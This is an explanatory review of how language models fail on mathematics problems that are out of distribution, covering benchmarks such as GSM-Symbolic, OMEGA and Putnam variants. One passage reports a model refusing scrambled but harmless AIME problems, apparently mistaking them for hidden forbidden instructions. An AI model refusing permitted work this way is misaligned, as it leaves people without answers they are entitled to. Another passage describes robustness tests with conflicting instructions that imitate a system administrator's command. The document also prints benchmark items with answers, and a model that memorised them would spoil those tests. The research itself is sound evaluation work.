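# Out-of-distribution failures of language models on mathematical problems, and what they mean for reliability in use

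## What makes a mathematical problem out of distribution for a language model?

A large language model is a neural network that generates text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Researchers often test these models on mathematics because the answers are easy to mark and good results seem to require reasoning. A problem is out of distribution (OOD) for a model if it comes from a different population of problems than the model's training data, and in distribution (ID) if it comes from the same population. Populations can differ in the wording, size, solution method or date of their problems, and a model may handle one of these differences but fail on another, so a claim that a problem is OOD needs to specify how the populations differ.

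### How models learn mathematics and how researchers test them

Training usually has several stages. In pretraining, developers adjust the network until it predicts the next token well across a very large body of text, most of it from the web. That text includes textbooks, forum answers and competition solutions, so a pretrained model has learned a good deal of mathematics. Amjad, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) point out in *Mathematical Reasoning in Large Language Models* that this objective rewards a plausible next token, and a series of plausible steps may not form a valid derivation. Fine-tuning continues the training on a smaller, selected set of text, such as problems with worked solutions.

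Many recent models also go through reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. The model attempts each problem many times, a program compares each final answer with the known one, and training makes the attempts that reached the correct answer more probable. Developers need only the answer to each problem, not a written solution.

A model can also write intermediate text, called a chain of thought, before its final answer. This text works like scratch paper because each new token depends on the tokens before it. A reasoning model is one trained, usually by reinforcement learning, to write a long chain of thought before answering.

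Three test sets come up throughout the research. GSM8K, which OpenAI introduced in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (2021), contains 8,500 grade-school word problems written by people, 7,500 for training and 1,000 for testing. Each takes two to eight steps of basic arithmetic to solve. In one problem, which appears in *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022), Natalia sells 48 clips in April and half as many in May, and the solver must find the total, 72.

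*Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* (2021) describes MATH, a set of 12,500 high-school competition problems in seven subjects, with difficulty levels from 1 to 5. Each problem comes with a worked solution, but a program marks only the final answer. The levels rank problems within a subject, according to *Right, Wrong, or Unfinished* (2026), so a level-5 prealgebra problem may well be easier than a level-3 problem in number theory. The American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) is a competition with 30 new questions a year, whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999. With so few questions, one more correct answer adds over three percentage points to a score.

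Huang, Guo and colleagues (2025) noted in *MATH-Perturb* that by early 2025 the best reasoning models already scored above 90% on MATH. But the MATH problems and their solutions are public, so a pretraining corpus may contain them. Contamination is the presence of test problems, or near copies of them, in the training data. A high score on a public test is therefore a weak guide to accuracy on problems of another kind, and to say more we need to define what counts as another kind.

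### What distribution shift means

The problems x in a training set and their correct answers y follow a joint probability distribution p(x, y), and so do those in a test. Distribution shift means that these two distributions differ. Since p(x, y) = p(x) p(y | x), they can differ in p(x), which describes which problems occur and how often, in p(y | x), which describes the correct answer to a given problem, or in both. *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* (Hupkes, Giulianelli and colleagues, 2022) uses this split to classify several hundred studies of generalisation.

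A change in p(x) alone is covariate shift. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) illustrates it with a classifier that learns cats and dogs from photographs and then has to label cartoons. The pictures look different, but what counts as a cat or a dog stays the same. A change in p(y | x) is concept shift, which Hupkes and colleagues also call label shift. The thesis *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing* (2021) reserves "label shift" for a change in how often each answer occurs. It also lists subpopulation shift, in which the groups of examples stay the same but their proportions change. An example is a test that covers the same topics as the training data but has twice as much geometry.

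Concept shift is rare in mathematics, because 7 + 8 is 15 in any corpus. It arises when someone redefines a term or changes a convention, such as by using base nine, where 7 + 8 is 16. Hupkes and colleagues describe a common way to handle such cases, which is to indicate the task in the input. Without that indication, nobody could mark the answer fairly. "What is 7 + 8 in base nine?" is a different problem from "What is 7 + 8?", and each has one right answer, so the concept shift becomes a covariate shift.

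*General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (Chen and Xia, 2026) shows that the usual definition of concept shift cannot be applied to test inputs outside the range of the training data. The training distribution does not define p(y | x) for an input it never produces, so there is nothing to compare the test answer with. The right answer to a new mathematical problem comes from mathematics, not from the data, so a marker can still judge the model wrong, but no statistical argument guarantees that the model will be right.

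*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) expresses the error of a model f on a test distribution Q as its error on the training distribution P plus the change in error due to the shift: R_Q(f) = R_P(f) + Δ(f). Δ(f) can be large because Q contains inputs that P does not cover, because the rule that determines the answers differs between P and Q, or because the model relies on a shortcut that worked only in P.

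*Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?* (Zhao, Tan and colleagues, 2025) gives an upper bound on how much a distribution shift can raise a model's expected loss. The paper measures the shift by total variation distance D, the largest difference between the probabilities that the training and test distributions give to any one set of problems and solutions. D is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they do not overlap. If the loss on a single problem lies between 0 and B, the expected test loss is at most the training loss, plus 2BD, plus a sampling term that shrinks as the training set grows.

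This bound is informative only for small shifts. When training and test share no problems, D is 1 and the bound is at least 2B, twice the largest possible loss. A large D does not imply failure, because the inequality limits the error only from above. Total variation also ignores how similar two problems are, so D is 1 whether the test problems are one size larger than any in training or come from another branch of mathematics.

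Chen and Xia instead use optimal transport, which measures the least movement needed to turn one distribution into the other and so treats similar problems as close. This requires a measure of distance between problems, and text similarity is a poor choice. Huang and colleagues took 279 MATH problems and wrote two altered versions of each, only one of which could still be solved by the original method. They then searched for the original of each altered version by comparing embeddings, which are numerical summaries of a text. The mean reciprocal rank, which is 1 when the right original always comes top, was 0.995 for the versions the original method still solved and 0.986 for the others. Both sets were therefore very close to their originals in text, even though the original method worked for only one of them.

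### Why the definition is hard to apply

Judging whether a problem is out of distribution requires knowing the training distribution. Developers of large models seldom publish their training data, and even published data is so large that it is hard to search for everything that resembles a given problem. Hupkes and colleagues found so many studies that assume a shift without checking the training data that they created a category for them, "assumed shift". One of their examples is BIG-bench, which includes several tasks for measuring generalisation, although the training data of the tested models was not public.

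Assumptions about which questions are rare in training data can easily be wrong. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) gives the question of whether a pound of feathers or a pound of lead is heavier as an example that may be unlikely in training data. The riddle is old and has circulated in many versions, so it could just as well be in distribution for a model trained on a web-scale corpus.

A model has more than one training distribution. Hupkes and colleagues distinguish the data distribution used in pretraining from those used in later training. A problem can be very different from the fine-tuning data but common in the pretraining text, so whether it is out of distribution depends on the training stage.

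Researchers can know exactly what a model's training data contains if they build the corpus themselves. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) used clean, machine-written children's stories and added spelling mistakes to the test texts, because a model trained only on those stories should have seen almost no mistakes. Zhao and colleagues trained models from scratch on strings of letters with two operations, one that moves each letter 13 places along the alphabet (APPLE becomes NCCYR) and one that shifts the letters one position to the left (APPLE becomes PPLEA). They can therefore grade exactly how far a test departs from the training data. A test may repeat the pairs of operations from training, combine known operations in a new pair, mix a known operation with an unknown one, or use only unknown operations. However, the tasks are artificial and the models trained this way have at most 3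 billion parameters, so any conclusion about a commercial model is an inference by analogy.

### Working definitions, applied to one counting problem

When a model's training data is unknown, researchers use working definitions that infer a shift from some visible property of the problem. A counting problem from the examples in *OMEGA* (Sun, Hu and colleagues, 2025) can illustrate these definitions. The task is to find how many distinct words of length 5 can be formed from three c's, two a's and two t's, where any string of letters counts as a word. One method is to list the possible mixes of letters (three c's and two a's, for instance) and count the orderings of each. There are six mixes, with 10, 10, 20, 30, 30 and 30 orderings, which makes 130 words. This will be the seed problem, meaning the original that is altered to produce variants.

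| Kind of shift | The problem after the change | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| None (seed problem) | Words of length 5 from three c's, two a's and two t's | 130 |
| Surface change | Words of length 4 from two m's, two o's and two p's | 54 |
| Method-changing edit | The seed, but only words whose letters are in alphabetical order | 6 |
| Redefined rules | The seed, with all numbers in base nine | 154 |
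| Publication after the training cutoff | The seed, in an examination paper newer than the model's data | 130 |
| Higher complexity | Words of length 9 from five c's, four a's and four t's | 13,146 |
| New combination | Five letters from the seed's stock at the corners of a regular pentagon, where rotations count as the same | 26 |
| New strategy | Words of length 20 from nineteen c's, nineteen a's and nineteen b's | 3,486,784,398 |

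A surface change alters names, numbers, wording or layout but leaves the solution method valid. Calling such a variant OOD assumes that the training data contain the seed problem, or many close relatives of it, but not the variant. This is plausible for a well-known competition problem, but much less so for an exercise that worksheet programs generate by the thousand with new numbers, because the variant is then as familiar as the seed.

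A method-changing edit is a small edit after which the original method no longer works. For example, if the letters must be in alphabetical order, each mix gives exactly one word, so the answer is 6 and counting the orderings would be a mistake. Huang and colleagues call this a hard perturbation, and they call a surface change a simple perturbation. Their 12 annotators kept both kinds of edit as small as possible and made sure that the answer always changed, so that a model could not score by recalling the original problem's answer. Typical method-changing edits raised the degree of a polynomial, made a number too large for brute force, or removed a symmetry that the original solution relied on. Calling the edited problem out of distribution assumes that the training data contain many similar-looking problems that the usual method solves, and few that it does not.

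Some problems redefine a rule, so the prompt states a convention that differs from the usual one. Calling such a problem out of distribution assumes that the usual convention dominates the training data. This is fairly safe for number bases, since base-ten numerals far outnumber all others in ordinary text. But base nine is rare rather than absent, because schools teach conversion between bases.

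A problem can also count as out of distribution because it was published after the model's training cutoff, a criterion based on the problem's history rather than its content. Some general evidence supports this criterion. In *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem*, Thomas, Block and Goldblum (2026) pretrained small models, each on a single year of web text, and tested them on text from other years. The models did worse as the gap in time grew, and the penalty was larger for later text than for earlier text. Results on dated benchmarks were less uniform. Two GPT-5.6 models were less accurate on more recent items in a citation task but more accurate on more recent items in a news task. None of the study's 12 datasets consists of mathematics problems.

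The main weakness of the date criterion in mathematics is that a new exam paper may contain an old problem. If an examiner set the seed problem for the first time next year, it would have the same six mixes and the same answer. Calling it OOD assumes that no near copy appeared earlier. A reliable cutoff date rules out only that the model has seen the exact text of the new paper.

### OMEGA's three axes

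OMEGA, a benchmark from the University of California, Berkeley, and the research institute Ai2, tests generalization along three axes: higher complexity, new combinations and new strategies. Sun and colleagues generate its problems with programs so that they can control what a model sees in fine-tuning and what it sees only in the test. The benchmark has 40 templates in six areas, from arithmetic to logic puzzles. Each template τ defines a type of problem, and a set of parameters θ specifies one instance of it. In the word-counting problem, θ would be the available letters and the word length.

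A function δ then assigns each θ a positive whole number, its complexity level. Depending on the template, this level reflects the number of letters, the size of a matrix, the number of vertices of a polygon, or the logarithm of the answer. Within each family of problems, instances with δ at or below a cutoff δ₀ supply the training data and the in-distribution test, and instances above it supply the out-of-distribution test. The cutoff is 2 in the fine-tuning experiments.

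The axes follow the cognitive scientist Margaret Boden's three types of creativity, which are exploring a familiar space of ideas, combining familiar ideas, and transforming the space itself. Exploratory generalisation means applying a known method to larger instances, such as counting rectangles in a twelve-sided polygon after practice on eight-sided ones. In *OMEGA*, a summary for general readers, Dziri (2025) compares it to multiplying seven-digit numbers after mastering six-digit ones. In the word-counting problem, the step to length 9 only raises the number of letter mixes from 6 to 15. These examples assume that training really stops at δ₀.

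Compositional generalisation means combining skills that the model has learned separately. For example, Sun and colleagues train on greatest common divisors of whole numbers and on roots of polynomials, then test on the greatest common divisor of two polynomials. They exclude problems that can be solved by simply applying one skill after the other. The pentagon variant combines word counting with the rotation of polygons. Every arrangement corresponds to five different words, one for each starting corner, so the answer is 130 / 5 = 26. Such a test assumes that the training data cover each skill but never the two together.

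Transformative generalisation means replacing a familiar tactic that fails or becomes impossibly long with a new one. In one OMEGA pair, the training problem is a cubic equation that can be solved by trying fractions as roots. The test problem, x⁵ + 10x³ + 20x − 4 = 0, has no such roots, but the substitution x = t − 2/t turns it into a quadratic equation in t⁵. Another example is counting the 20-letter words that can be made from three letters using at least two of them. Working through each possible combination of letter counts would take 228 cases. Counting all 3²⁰ strings and subtracting the three that repeat a single letter is far quicker. Such problems test transformative generalisation only if the training data do not already connect the new tactic with that type of problem.

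Sun and colleagues built their fine-tuning sets, of about 1,000 problems per setting, to satisfy these assumptions. Fine-tuning produced clear gains on the exploratory axis and little on the other two. The same models' pretraining data may not satisfy the assumptions, since algebra textbooks, for example, cover common divisors of polynomials. "OOD" in OMEGA therefore means OOD relative to the fine-tuning set. The benchmark also measures the accuracy of ready-made commercial models as complexity rises, but the level at which problems stop being familiar to those models is unknown.

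### Difficulty and distance from the training data

Several of the variants above show that a problem can be unfamiliar without being hard. The alphabetical version is easier than the seed, since one can write out all six words by hand, and the base-nine version adds only one conversion. Hard problems can also be familiar, as many level-5 MATH problems must be to a model whose corpus includes the MATH training set. *ResearchMath-14K* (2026) distinguishes three sources of difficulty: specialised knowledge, the need for a novel idea, and a long procedure. Only the need for a novel idea is close to what researchers mean by OOD.

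Long procedures cause the most confusion. Suppose a model handles each letter mix correctly at a constant rate of 98%, independently of the others. It then solves the seed, which has six mixes, in 89% of attempts. Its accuracy falls to 74% at 15 mixes and 1% at 228. A graph of accuracy against size would show a collapse, even though no step became less familiar.

Liang, Yuan and Zhou (2026), in *Understanding the Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs*, analyze problems that never occur in training as a whole, although each of their T steps does. Their example is translation from English to German by a model that has learned English to French and French to German. They prove that the error on the whole problem is at most a constant times the sum of the T single-step errors, where the constant depends on the length of a step but not on T. They also construct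 a task on which the error does grow in proportion to that sum. If the steps come from a shifted distribution, the bound gains an extra term for every step. A fall in accuracy on longer problems can therefore come from the number of steps or from the unfamiliarity of each step.

Most tests increase difficulty and unfamiliarity together. Huang and colleagues specify that their method-changing variants should require skills that are both different and harder. Sun and colleagues choose complexity measures so that a higher level needs more sophisticated reasoning, and set δ₀ at a level where the model, before fine-tuning, solves fewer than half of the training problems. The accuracy gap (accuracy on seed problems minus accuracy on their variants) therefore reflects both extra difficulty and unfamiliarity.

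A control can help show whether a model fails on larger instances because they are far from its training data. If a copy of the model trained on the larger instances too still fails on them, distance from the training data is not the main cause. If the copy succeeds, distance was at least part of the cause. Comparing different models gives weaker evidence. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* gives distribution shift as a possible reason why some models miscount the letters in a word, but puts more weight on the weakness of those models, since reasoning models count letters correctly.

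### Memorisation, brittleness and missing abstraction

A failure that comes from unfamiliarity can have different causes inside the model. Memorisation is success that depends on having seen the problem or a near copy of it. A model that has memorised the seed problem answers 130 but cannot find the 54 words made of m's, o's and p's. Huang and colleagues also use "memorisation" for a model that applies a learned technique without checking that it fits. Such a model would get 54 right but then answer 130 to the alphabetical version, where the answer is 6.

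A model is brittle if it has a working method for a problem but fails when an irrelevant detail changes. For example, it might count words correctly for many choices of letters and sizes, but fail when the same question is about coloured beads on a string with a marked end, or when the prompt includes a sentence about the price of the beads.

Missing abstraction means that a model has not learned the general rule, so it succeeds only within the range of cases seen in training. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) gives one explanation: more than one rule can fit the training examples, and a preference for simple rules may lead a model to a shortcut that fits them all but is not the intended rule. If the training data stopped at seven letters, such a model could count words correctly for every stock of up to seven letters, whatever the letters were named, and fail at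 eight.

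## Do models fail when only the wording, names or numbers change?

A model that has a working method for a problem should solve it just as often after a surface change. Many models from 2024 solved fewer problems after such changes, some far fewer. The strongest models tested in 2026 lose only a few points of accuracy on most surface changes, but smaller models still fail on some of them. Nearly all of this evidence is hard to interpret because small accuracy gaps may be due to chance and some variants are harder than the original problems.

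### Templates and irrelevant clauses

In the best-known test, *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) at Apple turned 100 problems from the GSM8K test set into templates. They replaced names and numbers with variables, gave each variable a range of values, and added conditions that keep the answer a whole number. In the problem about Natalia's clips, for example, the April sales would become an even number n, and the answer 3n/2.

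A program then drew 50 sets of values for each template, which gave 50 test sets of 100 problems. Every variant needs the same steps as its seed. The researchers kept the numbers close to the original ranges so that harder arithmetic would not explain a drop in accuracy. They also reviewed ten variants of each template by hand and rechecked any problem that fewer than two models solved.

They tested 25 models, most of them small open-weight models (ones with published parameters). Accuracy varied between test sets, with a gap between the best and worst of more than 12 points for Gemma2-9B and about 15 for Phi-3.5-mini. For 21 of the 25 models, the score on the seeds was above the centre of the scores on the variants. Changing only the names made little difference, while changing the numbers lowered accuracy more. The drop was negligible for GPT-4o and Llama 3 8B.

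Adding an irrelevant clause lowered accuracy far more, by up to 65%. In the clip problem, the clause might say that five of the clips sold in May were slightly smaller than the rest. The answer is still 72, but a model may subtract the five. Models still struggled with such clauses when the prompt included several worked examples of the same question. Mirzadeh and colleagues suggest that training problems contain only the information needed to solve them, so models learn to use every number in a problem.

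### How large a gap can chance produce?

If a model has the same probability p of solving each of n questions, the standard error of its score is √(p(1 − p)/n). On the 30 questions of one year's AIME, a model with p = 0.9 has a standard error of √(0.09/30) = 0.055, or 5.5 percentage points. The difference between its scores on two separate sets of 30 questions has a standard error of 7.7 points, so even a gap of 15 points could be due to chance.

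Each GSM-Symbolic test set has 100 problems. At 85% accuracy, the standard error is 3.6 points, so the best and worst of 50 such sets would typically differ by about 16 points (4.5 standard errors). The expected spread is somewhat smaller if a model always solves some templates and never solves others. Even so, an ordinary error rate would produce spreads of roughly 12 to 15 points without any special sensitivity to names or numbers.

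The gap between seeds and variants is harder to dismiss, because 21 of 25 models score higher on the seeds. But all the models answered the same 100 seeds, so these are not 25 independent results. If the original numbers happened to be slightly easier than the drawn ones, nearly every model would do better on the seeds, and contamination would have the same effect. Nezhurina, Cipolina-Kun and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting generalization deficits in large language and reasoning models*, find no conclusive evidence in GSM-Symbolic that strong models break down on simple problems. This criticism applies to the smaller gaps, but not to a 65% drop, which is far too large to be sampling error.

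Pairing each variant with its own seed gives a more precise comparison. If, out of n pairs, b change from right to wrong and c change from wrong to right, the accuracy gap is (b − c)/n, with a standard error of √(b + c − (b − c)²/n)/n. Pairs in which the model gets both problems right or both wrong add no noise.

### Newer models on the same problems

Golsefid (2026) reused the same 100 seeds in *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations*. A language model wrote the variants, and automatic checks rejected those that altered the meaning, leaving 4,473 tests. The table gives accuracy in per cent for the tests that keep the original answer. Every row except the first gives more weight to variants whose text changed more.

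| Change | o4-mini | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-4o mini | Phi-4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (seed problems) | 98.0 | 94.3 | 89.3 | 72.3 |
| Paraphrase | 96.5 | 91.7 | 86.7 | 68.5 |
| Misspellings and other noise | 98.9 | 93.5 | 85.3 | 47.2 |
| Formatting | 98.5 | 94.6 | 81.2 | 73.2 |
| Irrelevant sentences | 96.6 | 94.7 | 68.3 | 72.9 |
| Extra background text | 99.0 | 93.4 | 64.8 | 77.6 |
| Conflicting instructions | 87.1 | 74.0 | 69.2 | 56.1 |

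When irrelevant sentences were added, GPT-4o mini lost 21 points, while o4-mini, a reasoning model, lost 1.4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash lost none. Golsefid's sentences only had to suit the topic, whereas the clauses added in the 2024 experiment seemed to matter to the solution, so this is not an exact repeat. Weaker models also differ in which changes affect them. Phi-4-mini, a small open-weight model, ignored irrelevant sentences but lost 25 points when misspellings and other noise were added.

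Every model performed worse when given conflicting instructions, which ranged from a mild suggestion to use the wrong operation to text that imitated a system administrator's command. These instructions differ from a new name or a misspelling because a model has to select which instruction to follow before it can do the mathematics.

*Numeracy in Large Language Models* (Ni, 2026) reports results for more recent models. GPT-5.4 solved 96.8% of GSM-Symbolic variants, and 94.3% when the problems had an added clause. The other results in the same table are hard to believe. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 75.7% on the main set but 85.5% with the added clause, and Gemini 3 with minimal reasoning scored 26.4% on the main set. Yet the same Gemini setting reached 92.5% on elementary number tasks, and Ni states that frontier models exceed 95% on GSM8K. Ni's explanation is that skill with isolated numbers does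 not always carry over to word problems, but a fault in how the test extracted or marked answers would explain the low scores equally well.

Ni's other tests show that new numbers are not always a surface change. The same method works for longer numbers, but the calculation takes more steps. On elementary tasks, GPT-5.4 fell from 76.6% to 40.2% when the numbers became longer. Gemini 3 fell from 92.5% to 63.4% with minimal reasoning, but only from 86.4% to 85.0% with extended reasoning, which used 21 times as many tokens. A test of surface changes must therefore keep the numbers about the same size, as GSM-Symbolic did.

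The way a number is written can also matter. Ni gives the example of some models ranking 9.11 above 9.9. Tokenisers often split these numbers at the decimal point, so 11 and 9 become separate tokens, and a model may compare them as whole numbers.

### The Alice in Wonderland problem

Nezhurina and colleagues looked for much larger swings on a much simpler problem. Alice has N brothers and M sisters, and the question is how many sisters her brother has. The answer is M + 1, because Alice is also his sister. They wrote four variations:

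| Variation | Brothers | Sisters | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 6 | 7 |
| 2 | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| 4 | 4 | 1 | 2 |

None of these changes affects the structure or difficulty of the problem. Variations 2 and 3 mention the sisters first and the other two mention the brothers first, so the wording changes slightly as well as the numbers.

GPT-4 answered variation 3 correctly in almost none of 60 attempts and variation 4 in almost all of them. The standard error of a success rate from 60 attempts is at most 6.5 percentage points, so chance cannot explain the difference. The pattern was similar whether the prompt asked for careful thought or for the answer alone. Across the variations, GPT-4o averaged 59% correct, Claude 3 Opus 51% and GPT-4 48%. Most other models averaged below 40%, and several never gave a correct answer.

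Low randomness in the models' output may exaggerate these swings. Nezhurina and colleagues ran the models at a temperature of 0.1, a setting at which a model nearly always picks its most probable next token. If one answer is slightly more probable than the others, the model will then give it almost every time, and its success rate will be close to 0 or 1. The researchers report that other settings produced the same main pattern. But 60 attempts at one prompt test only one instance of the problem, and the researchers acknowledge the small range of variations as a key limitation.

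Control problems helped narrow down the cause. They kept the same family but asked how many brothers Alice's sister has (N), how many siblings Alice has (N + M), or how many girls the family has in total (M + 1). Models that failed on the original question did well on all three, and the large swings mostly disappeared. The models could therefore read the numbers, add them, and count Alice as a girl, but had difficulty combining these steps from the brother's point of view.

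Some later models solved the original problem but failed on a close variant. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released a month after the problem became public, answered nearly all four variations correctly. It did much worse on an unpublished version that asks how many brothers Alice has if she and Bob are siblings, she has three sisters, and Bob has six brothers. Llama 3.1 8B showed the same pattern after fine-tuning on examples of the original template. Nezhurina and colleagues suspect contamination, although the problem had little time to enter Claude's training data in a month.

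To test reasoning models, they used newer versions of the problem, including one that replaces siblings with male and female friends who all know each other. Across three such versions, the largest conventional models scored well below 20%, most reasoning models with 32 billion parameters between 30% and 60%, and o3-mini and o1-preview above 70%. The two OpenAI models' scores also changed little between variations, though contamination remains possible because their training data is secret.

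DeepSeek-R1 scored 97% on a 500-problem selection from MATH but 59% on the friends problem, and its score varied widely between versions of that problem. One of the smaller models distilled from it, R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, scored 94% on the MATH selection and 0.3% on the friends problem. Reasoning training raised average success but did not make all these models reliable.

### Renamed variables in Putnam problems

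Harder problems leave more room for errors. In *An Investigation of Robustness of LLMs in Mathematical Reasoning*, Hao, Zhai and Wan (2025) rewrote 1,051 problems from the Putnam, a mathematics competition for university students. They made four versions of each problem by changing only the names of variables and parameters. A radius r could become a descriptive word, an unrelated noun, a misleading mathematical term or a random string of letters. Renaming is a more superficial change than the simple perturbations of Huang and colleagues, which also change the answer.

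A fifth version changed the mathematical setting and the answer but kept the plan of the proof. In one problem about the best shape for a buoy, two cones became one and the painted area changed. The steps were still to write down the surface and volume, eliminate a variable, and differentiate, but the answer changed from a simple ratio to the root of a cubic equation.

Across 18 models, no renaming lowered accuracy by more than 5.6 points. Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy fell from 78.4% to between 72.8% and 75.2%, depending on the type of name. With o3, descriptive names raised accuracy from 51.5% to 52.8%, and random strings lowered it to 46.8%. The changed settings lowered accuracy more, by 14.9 points for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 12.9 for o3.

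The larger drop is partly due to the new versions being harder. Another language model compared each original with its changed-setting version, without seeing the test results, and judged 487 of the new versions harder and 27 easier. On the remaining 537 pairs, average accuracy fell by 3.4 points, from 21.5% to 18.1%, a loss of about a sixth of the original accuracy, compared with about a third across the full set. The largest average loss from renaming on the same 537 problems was 2.0 points, so when difficulty is roughly equal, changing the setting lowers accuracy only slightly more than changing the names.

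Hao and colleagues also measured how often models missed a variant of a problem they had solved in its original form. The rate was about 34% for renamings and 57% for changed settings. These rates make surface failures look more serious than the small drops in accuracy do. Overall accuracy changed little under renaming because many problems also switched from wrong to right. Each model tried each version only once in the main test, and answers can vary between runs, so some correct answers would have been lost even with the text unchanged. Measuring how the new names affected individual problems would require a second run on the originals.

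Giving models the beginning of an expert's solution fixed some of their failures on renamed problems, but 55% to 60% of the failures remained. Giving them the beginning of their own correct solution to the original problem, with the new names substituted, had no clear benefit. This should have helped if unfamiliar names were the only cause, so some of these failures probably come from unstable solution attempts.

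A check on the newer DeepSeek-V4-Pro found larger gaps. With changed settings, 24 of 76 problems went from right to wrong and 6 went the other way, a drop of 23.7 points with a standard error of 6.7. Random names lowered accuracy by 11.8 points on 85 problems (p = 0.021). The other three renamings lowered it by 3.5 to 8.1 points, none of which was statistically significant. One p-value of 0.021 among four renamings is weak evidence that renaming hurts accuracy, but nothing in the check suggests that newer models have become immune to it.

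### Scrambled text with the decoding rule supplied

Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reasoning Benchmark*, left the mathematics of AIME problems alone and disguised the text. Their 13 transformations fall into four groups:

- Word substitutions add double negations, swap words for their opposites, or wrap terms in meaningless notation.
- Interleaving mixes two problems line by line, word by word or character by character, and the model must solve only one of them.
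- Reversals change the order of the sentences, the words, or the letters within each word.
- Grid layouts place the text in a zigzag, around a rectangle, or in rows or columns that alternate in direction.

A program can reverse every transformation exactly. The prompt told the model to recover the original problem before solving it and explained the rule in plain English, except for double negations, which need no explanation. Eight models tried each of the 60 problems from 2024 and 2025 either 8 or 16 times.

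Average accuracy fell by only 3% for GPT-5.4 and 8% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, but by 53% for Nemotron-7B and 47% for Qwen3-30B, both open-weight reasoning models that do well on the ordinary text. Word substitutions had a fairly small effect on all the models. Accuracy was lowest with layouts that break words into separate characters, where Qwen3-30B and another open-weight model dropped to zero on some tasks.

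Claude Opus 4.6's score fell by 52%, mostly because it refused to answer. Golikov and colleagues suspect that its safety filters mistook the scrambled text for an attempt to hide forbidden instructions. A refusal is useless to someone who needs the answer, but it does not show that the model failed at the mathematics, and it is easier to notice than a wrong number.

The low scores of the open-weight models are also hard to interpret, because a model has to decode the text before it can solve the problem. On the 2024 problems, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 99% when the text ran back and forth in rows and 65% when it ran up and down in columns. The mathematics was identical, so the extra failures came from reading the grid. Golikov and colleagues measured final accuracy and output length, which don't show whether a model that failed had recovered the right problem.

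They also counted an answer as wrong if it reached the limit of 32,000 tokens. When the text was arranged around a rectangle, Nemotron-7B wrote 27,000 tokens on average and solved none of the problems. Some of these attempts may have reached the limit before finishing. The results show that small models handle strange layouts badly, but are weaker evidence that the models' mathematical reasoning depends on familiar text.

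### Several problems in one prompt

To remove decoding from the test, Golikov and colleagues gave models several ordinary problems in one prompt and graded only the last. Its wording was unchanged, but the model had already written solutions to the earlier problems. Accuracy on the last problem declined in all five open-weight models, which ranged from 7 to 120 billion parameters. The commercial models lost less accuracy, though the researchers tested them only on prompts with one problem and prompts with four.

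Golikov and colleagues attribute the decline to attention, the mechanism by which a model weighs earlier tokens when it produces the next one. They measured how much weight the three smaller models put on each part of the text for a few problems. While the models were solving the fourth problem, 10% to 16.5% of the attention in the middle and later layers went to the three earlier problems and their solutions. The researchers suggest that this irrelevant material interferes with the current problem.

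The measurements do not establish this. If the four solutions are of similar length, the earlier ones make up at least three quarters of the problem text while the model writes the last one, so an attention share of 10% to 16.5% means the models already ignored most of that text. The figures are also averages over samples, so they do not show whether attention to earlier problems was higher when the final answer was wrong.

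Other causes could produce the same decline. Models may have seen few training prompts that contain several competition problems, or they may cut their reasoning short after a long output. Some attempts also reached the limit of 128,000 tokens. Researchers could test these explanations by deleting the earlier solutions before the model starts the last problem and, in a separate run, replacing them with unrelated text of the same length. If accuracy recovered in both runs, that would suggest the earlier mathematics had interfered. If it recovered only after deletion, the length of the text would be enough to explain the decline.

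### Logic problems that separate wording from structure

In *Evaluating Robustness of Reasoning Models on Parameterized Logical Problems*, Es-sebbani, Marquer and colleagues (2026) built problems whose wording and structure can be varied separately. Each problem is a list of conditions that each join two statements with "or", such as "Ann is on the Blue team or Ben is on the Red team". The solver must decide whether all the conditions can be true at once. This type of problem, called 2-SAT, can be solved quickly and exactly. If Ann is not on the Blue team, Ben must be on the Red team, and the solver can follow such implications until they either fit together or contradict each other.

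The programs that generate these problems can reorder the conditions, rename the people, or add conditions that do not affect the answer. They can also present the same logic as a puzzle about teams, doors or party guests. Separately, they can lengthen the chain of implications that leads to a contradiction. The researchers wrote ten problems for each setting and worded each one six ways.

Accuracy fell sharply as problems grew. On lists with a contradiction, it fell from 100% to 76.7% for Qwen3-Next 80B and from 91.7% to 40% for GPT-OSS 120B when the number of conditions rose from 5 to 100. The same six wordings appeared at every size, so a change of theme cannot explain these drops. Larger problems contain more text as well as longer chains, but Es-sebbani and colleagues also report sharp changes in accuracy when the structure changed and the surface statistics did not.

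Marking only a model's yes-or-no answer can hide its failure to solve the problem. Slides by Es-Sebbani and colleagues for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning show that GPT-OSS 120B correctly answered that a solution exists for every solvable problem with 50 conditions. But when it had to give the solution, only 8.3% of its assignments satisfied every condition. Llama 3.3 70B was right on all the smallest solvable problems and none of the smallest contradictory ones, which suggests that it nearly always answered yes. A model that gives the same answer to every problem would look stable under any change of wording.

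### Where surface failures remain

Failures caused by surface changes have declined most in strong commercial models. On school-level problems, paraphrases, misspellings and irrelevant sentences now reduce the better models' accuracy so little that a test with 100 seeds can barely detect the drop. GPT-5.4 loses little accuracy on average when AIME problems are scrambled, which suggests that this stability extends to harder mathematics and much stranger text. Reasoning training probably helps, since it lets a model restate a problem before solving it, but the results for DeepSeek-R1 and the small open-weight models show that it is not enough.

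Models can still fail when they have to work with individual characters, when the prompt contains competing instructions, and when the problem is already near the limit of what they can solve. In that last case, changing only the names can turn a correct answer into a wrong one, but so can a second attempt at the same text. Refusals are a separate weakness, found even in a strong model such as Claude Opus 4.6.

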